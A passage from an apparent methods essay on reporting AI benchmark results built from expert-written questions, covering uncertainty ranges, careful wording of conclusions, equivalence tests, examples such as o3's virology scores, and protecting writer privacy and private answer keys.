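If evaluators know nothing about how the missing experts would answer, a numerical range is almost useless. Either system could in principle lead by 100 points on those experts' questions, so if they make up 30% of the relevant specialists, the overall lead could be anywhere between about −25 and 35 points, even before sampling error. In this case it is better to state the gap in words: "All writers trained in one country, and the test provides no evidence about specialists trained elsewhere."

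A range becomes useful once evaluators know something specific. In the example, switching to the neighbour's guideline takes twelve right answers from A and gives twelve to B, which turns a lead of 7.5 points into a deficit of 12.5. If a share q of the specialists that the conclusion should cover follow the neighbour's guideline, and the guidelines affect no other comparison, then

A's lead = 7.5 − 20q points.

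A is ahead if q is below 37.5%. Readers can use the value of q that fits their own case. Each result still has a sampling error of roughly 13 points either way, so the range should appear alongside the interval.

The choice of questions can cause the same kind of bias. The usual intervals assume a random sample, but only 17.1% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used any random sampling. If writers chose their own topics, evaluators should say so and list the topics that nobody covered.

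### Choosing the words

The wording of a conclusion can claim much more than the numbers support.

| The data support | The data do not support |
|---|---|
| "A scored 7.5 points higher on these 120 questions." | "A is more accurate than B." |
| "The test detected no difference. A's true lead could plausibly be anywhere from −5 to 20 points." | "There is no difference between A and B." |
| "A's answers matched these specialists' references more often." | "A gives better advice." |
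| "A stays ahead without any one writer." | "The result does not depend on who wrote the questions." |
| "Changing the references reduced A's lead by 10 points (−4 to 24)." | "B is better under the second references." |

A claim that two systems do not differ needs its own evidence. Evaluators can choose the largest difference that would not matter, such as 5 points, and call the systems equivalent if the whole 90% interval for the difference lies between −5 and 5. A 90% interval is standard here because it corresponds to testing each limit at the 5% level. For A and B, the interval is about −3 to 18, which extends above 5, so the result does not show that they are equivalent. If the systems were equal and disagreed on 27.5% of questions, an evaluation would need about 940 independent questions to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence.

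The report on o3 shows how a tie can mislead. On a multiple-choice version of the Virology Capabilities Test, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. When the test's makers later used their recommended format, which requires a model to find all the correct options, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. It would therefore have been wrong to report the tie as "no improvement in virology", though accurate to report no difference on the multiple-choice version.

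Similar care is needed when most comparisons favour a system. *PaperCritic*'s 4-billion-parameter model led DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 5.82 points, with a paired interval of −0.75 to 12.62. The intervals for its leads over the other four baselines excluded zero. A report can fairly say that the model scored higher than DeepSeek-V4-Flash on these papers but may not be better. A claim about all five comparisons at once would need intervals about 31% wider.

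Kulshreshtha and colleagues are similarly careful about Hindi, where annotator A's lead over annotator B became a small deficit under the reviewers' reference. Chance could explain the deficit, so they conclude only that the reference changed the comparison, not that annotator B was better.

### Space, privacy and leaked questions

Reporting all this need not take much space. The table for A and B has eleven rows, and most of the details can go in an appendix or a data file. A headline needs only the score, the interval, the number of questions and the number of writers, as in "A led by 7.5 points (−5.2 to 20.2; 120 questions, 12 writers)". Reuel and colleagues keep a short plain-language view and a detailed technical view of the same record, because the policy staff they interviewed had little time to piece technical results together.

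Privacy is a more serious objection. In a group of twelve, a specialism and a country of training may identify someone, and a list of that person's disputed answers could then be embarrassing. Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn that reporting standards should not push researchers to collect sensitive details they do not need. Evaluators can publish counts by field and by country in separate tables, merge categories with only one or two people, and keep backgrounds out of the file with the identifiers. They can compare the groups themselves and publish the results. They can also credit experts who want it in the acknowledgements, without linking them to their questions.

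Even if a contract forbids releasing data on individual questions, evaluators can usually publish one row per writer, with the number of questions and the number each system got right. From twelve such rows, readers can recalculate the clustered interval and the lead with each writer left out in turn.

The third worry is that developers will train on published questions, which would make later scores meaningless. A file of identifiers and scores contains no questions, so evaluators can release it even for a private test. They should leave out the models' answers, because an answer marked correct reveals the answer key. Reed and colleagues recommend publishing a single example question, from which readers can learn a lot about a test without seeing much of it. The safest example is a question that does not count towards the score.

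Outsiders still can't check a private test's answer key for errors. For sensitive material, McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving the details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and including its statement in the published report. Readers have to trust that body, so it should state what it checked, for example whether its own specialists answered a random sample of the questions without seeing the key.
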